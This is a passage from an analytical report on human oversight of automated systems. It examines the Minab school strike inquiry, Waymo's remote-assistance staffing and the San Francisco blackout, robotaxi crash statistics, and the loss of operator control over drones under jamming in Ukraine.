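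The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials wanted to delay publication until after the elections. News searches up to 4 December found no sign of the report's release.

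*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites anonymous officials involved in the investigation. They said that the military still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown changes there for years, and that no one corrected the entry during several stages of review. They also said that some staff had relied too much on Maven, the military's targeting software. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that there was no evidence that it was at fault and that it was not responsible for the underlying data. None of this is a published finding, and no published official finding attributes the error to AI.

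Nobody has yet publicly answered for the strike. At a congressional hearing in May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, would not acknowledge American responsibility (Turan, *US lawmaker presses CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The mission called for full compensation for the victims (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have little effect if officials could keep describing the investigation as unfinished.

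### What the case files leave out

The table lists the last relevant human decision before each harm, as far as it is known. The final column leaves out the victims and their families.

| Case | Last human decision | Main supervisory fault | Who bore the consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Vasquez looked away from the road | Uber did not monitor its operators or deal with complacency | Vasquez received probation; Uber paid a settlement and lost permission to test in Arizona |
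| *Benavides v. Tesla*, crash in 2019 | McGee bent down for his phone while pressing the accelerator | The jury found a defective design and inadequate warnings | Tesla owes about $243 million unless its appeal succeeds; McGee settled |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Engineers had programmed the car to pull over after certain collisions | The car could move after a crash without anyone checking around it | Cruise lost its permits and paid fines and a settlement; managers lost their jobs |
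| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The crew fired within about a minute | Broad missile criteria, poor communications and training to trust the system | The published inquiry recommended no punishment |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | An officer ordered the launchers to be ready | Automatic firing, with too little operator control | The Defense Science Board's summary recommended no punishment |
| Lavender, from 2023 (disputed) | Officers allegedly approved targets in about 20 seconds | Allegedly, a check that could not catch most errors | Nobody, as far as the public record shows |
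| Minab, 2026 | Not published | The UN mission found outdated intelligence and inadequate verification | Nobody so far |

These cases can't show how often human supervision works, because an inquiry usually begins only after supervision has failed. If operators catch 990 of 1,000 dangerous faults, the ten they miss become case files, and someone who reads only those files will find that the human failed every time. The same selection makes machines look bad, since there is no inquiry when a missile battery correctly ignores an airliner.

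Investigators also know the outcome of the decisions they judge. Now that Herzberg is dead, a second operator in the Uber car looks like an obvious precaution. To judge the decision to remove that operator fairly, investigators would need to know what Uber's managers had been told about distraction, and whether other test programmes managed safely with one person. The safety board could get such evidence because it can compel companies to hand over documents, but settlements usually keep it private.

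The public record has larger gaps in military cases. The public has seen only a summary of the Defense Science Board's study and an edited version of the Tornado inquiry. Public accounts of Lavender consist of anonymous claims and an official denial. The UN report on Minab was written by experts who had no access to the Pentagon's files. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the Minab strike. Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details of targeting secret, but they also decide which of their own mistakes outsiders can study. They hardly ever publish records of strikes that an approver stopped in time, which would be just as useful to study.

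## Observations of fleets and weapons in use

Unlike accident inquiries, fleet logs could show how well supervision works in routine operation. The most detailed public figures are about Waymo's fleet, and most come from the company itself.

### How remote assistance works

In a letter dated 17 February 2026, Waymo said that nobody continuously watches its taxis. When a taxi's software encounters something ambiguous, like an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to a pool of remote agents. A free agent with the right certificate reviews the request and sends advice, such as a path around the obstacle. The software can use or reject the advice, and it controls the steering and brakes throughout. The exchange takes seconds, after which the agent returns to the pool. Senator Edward J. Markey's office published the letter with other companies' replies to his questions.

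According to the letter, the software resolves most requests by itself before an agent answers. But in a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo describes a different arrangement at traffic lights that have lost power. A car there may request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to cross, and it won't cross until the agent replies, which puts the agent in the loop in Baum and Laux's terms. The same agent can therefore be an adviser on one request and an approver on the next.

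Other companies divide the work differently. Motional's agents can approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another. Tesla's agents can drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies.

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But his report cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. The case shows that the software doesn't always catch an agent's mistake, though one case can't show how often this happens.

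### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. About half of its agents work in the Philippines. The rest, including the whole team that handles collisions and emergencies, work in the United States. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day, gives the same totals and reports the cars drive over four million miles a week.

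That makes about 43 cars per agent, but the ratio doesn't measure actual workload, because some cars are parked or charging and not every agent can take every request. The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, so it may not have to hire agents in proportion to the fleet.

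An outsider would need to know how often the cars ask for help to check that claim, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo argued that the raw number isn't material because the software resolves most requests on its own. It could address that objection by publishing how many requests agents answered and how long the cars waited. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but the total number of interactions could have risen over the same period. Waymo's letter mentions an independent audit of its remote assistance, but an audit doesn't replace public figures on workload.

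In his report, Markey also criticises the longer message delay for agents in the Philippines, a median of 250 milliseconds each way compared with 150 in the United States. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an agent needs several seconds to read the request. His complaint that overseas agents need no American driving licence is more serious, although Waymo says it trains them in local road rules.

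### What happens when requests double

Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes an agent one minute. These figures are invented because the real ones are secret. The cars would then create 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 50 agents busy. With 70 on duty, few cars would wait long.

If requests double to 6,000 an hour, answering them takes 100 agents. The 70 agents can answer only 4,200, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After one hour, a car that sends a request waits about 26 minutes for an answer. Even if demand then returns to normal, the agents need another hour and a half to clear the queue.

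One city can cause this by itself, much as one gust front could overload the drone company's employee. If 600 of the cars go from one request an hour to six, the fleet's total requests double.

Extra agents would solve the problem, but the company would have to keep them on call for a few bad days a year. It could instead let the software proceed without confirmation in more situations, at some risk of a crash, or take cars off the road as soon as the queue starts to grow.

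### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. But some cars requested confirmation first, and the company says a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

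City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

The authority also says that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, but Waymo reported in its filing that only 829 operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The larger number may be a count of stalls rather than cars, since one car can stall several times. San Francisco told the state regulator that the city's own records couldn't give a complete picture, and it relied partly on data from Waymo.

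Waymo was slow to withdraw its cars. At 4 pm it told a newspaper it was still serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). At 5:46 pm the mayor texted its chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and Waymo paused the service at 6 pm. A city employee who phoned the company spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

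It is unclear why 70 agents were too few. One-minute checks for all 7,000 crossings, spread evenly from noon to 6 pm, would have occupied about 19 agents. The requests probably came in bursts, cars stuck in traffic may have sent repeat requests, and the agents also had other cities to serve. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to tell which of these mattered most.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports another cause, that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators had required one. If he is right, a rule meant to keep people involved made the disruption worse. But requiring a car to have a connection is different from requiring it to wait for an answer at a junction, and Waymo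 attributes the disruption to the waiting.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence supports him, since each car that stopped and waited was following its design, and an agent with a long queue couldn't have answered much faster. Managers had decided how many agents to employ, how to staff the emergency phone line and when to suspend the service.

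The power cut also shows a drawback of requiring approval. A car waiting for permission is unlikely to hit anyone, but it may block an ambulance. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free the cars in a particular order. That is hard if each agent sees each request as a separate problem.

Waymo apologised at the hearing and took full responsibility for the communication failures, but it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. In January it had refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). An apology without these figures meets only part of the duty to explain. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, said the outage showed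 the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### Crash rates against human drivers

On an average day, Waymo's record is very good. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

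| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and they include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two injury rates would still be about 74% without this adjustment.

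The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

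This is an outside check on the crashes, but the mileage still came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the institute's announcement, also warns that reading every report by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

The institute's study covers no freeway driving, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. Another limit is that many robotaxis drive empty, with no passenger to injure. Jang (2026) estimates the effect of this in a preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and in 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. The estimate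 rests on only 80 crashes with passengers. It also concerns how often crashes injure someone, so it doesn't affect the finding that Waymo has fewer crashes.

Empty cars also add traffic. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If the same were true everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the human benchmark. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, since human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares.

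The benchmark covers all human drivers, including impaired ones, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo would meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Company crash reports also need checking because their wording may obscure which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact suggested that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. When Jang had a language model read the companies' written descriptions of these crashes, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang thinks the model picked up the companies' way of presenting events. A human investigator without access to the sensor data might do the same.

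These rates are limited as a way to judge supervision, mainly because they measure the software, the operating limits and the remote agents together, so they can't show how many crashes the agents prevented or caused. They also leave out harm without a collision, such as blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

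### Delivery drones

The evidence cited here isn't enough to assess delivery drones in the same way, because it includes no incident rate and no ratio of aircraft to supervisors, whether approved by a regulator or achieved in service. Zipline had made a million deliveries by April 2024, which shows that a company can operate on a large scale, but not how many drones each person oversaw or how often one of them failed to respond.

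Even if a company made a million deliveries without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as three injuries per million, at 95% confidence. The average number of machines per supervisor can also mislead, so regulators should ask for the number at the busiest minute of the day and the share of alerts that staff answered in time.

### The last human decision in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming can end supervision partway through an attack. Carey's essay for the Lieber Institute cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front, where drones make movement close to suicidal. Carey writes that jamming there routinely cuts the link between operator and drone. Some drones have automated terminal guidance, which steers them to the target after they lose contact, so the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of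 metres before impact.

A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to arrive. If the link fails at lock-on, nobody can call off the attack when a soldier raises his hands or a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The attack still satisfies the human-in-the-loop model because the operator chose the target. But she loses the chance to cancel, which Article 57 requires attackers to use if they can.

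Carey says that Ukraine plans to have fewer operators supervise more aircraft and to move to fully autonomous attacks, in which nobody would choose the individual target. The plan doesn't show that such attacks are common now.

Carey uses these observations to argue for his map-based system, so he has a reason to stress how badly approval works. His essay also contains no original field data. A sample of flight logs giving the times of lock-on, loss of signal and impact would be better evidence, but armies and drone makers hold those logs.

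### Who answers for the crashes that remain

Waymo's rate implies about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. Even if both figures are right, they don't show why a car hit a particular cyclist. The cause might be another driver, a software fault, an agent's bad advice or a road that the company should have kept its cars off, and different people would be responsible in each case.

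Avoiding about 840 crashes is a strong reason to allow the service. It doesn't excuse a careless decision within the service, just as having the best survival rate in the country doesn't excuse a surgeon from explaining why she left a swab inside a patient.

Operating data can, however, change what people should have known. After the power cut, Waymo's managers could no longer say that nobody had foreseen so many cars needing help at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock in the city on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor asked the state for tougher standards. The cause may have been different, but this time the managers had to explain what they had changed in the previous six months and how they had tested it.
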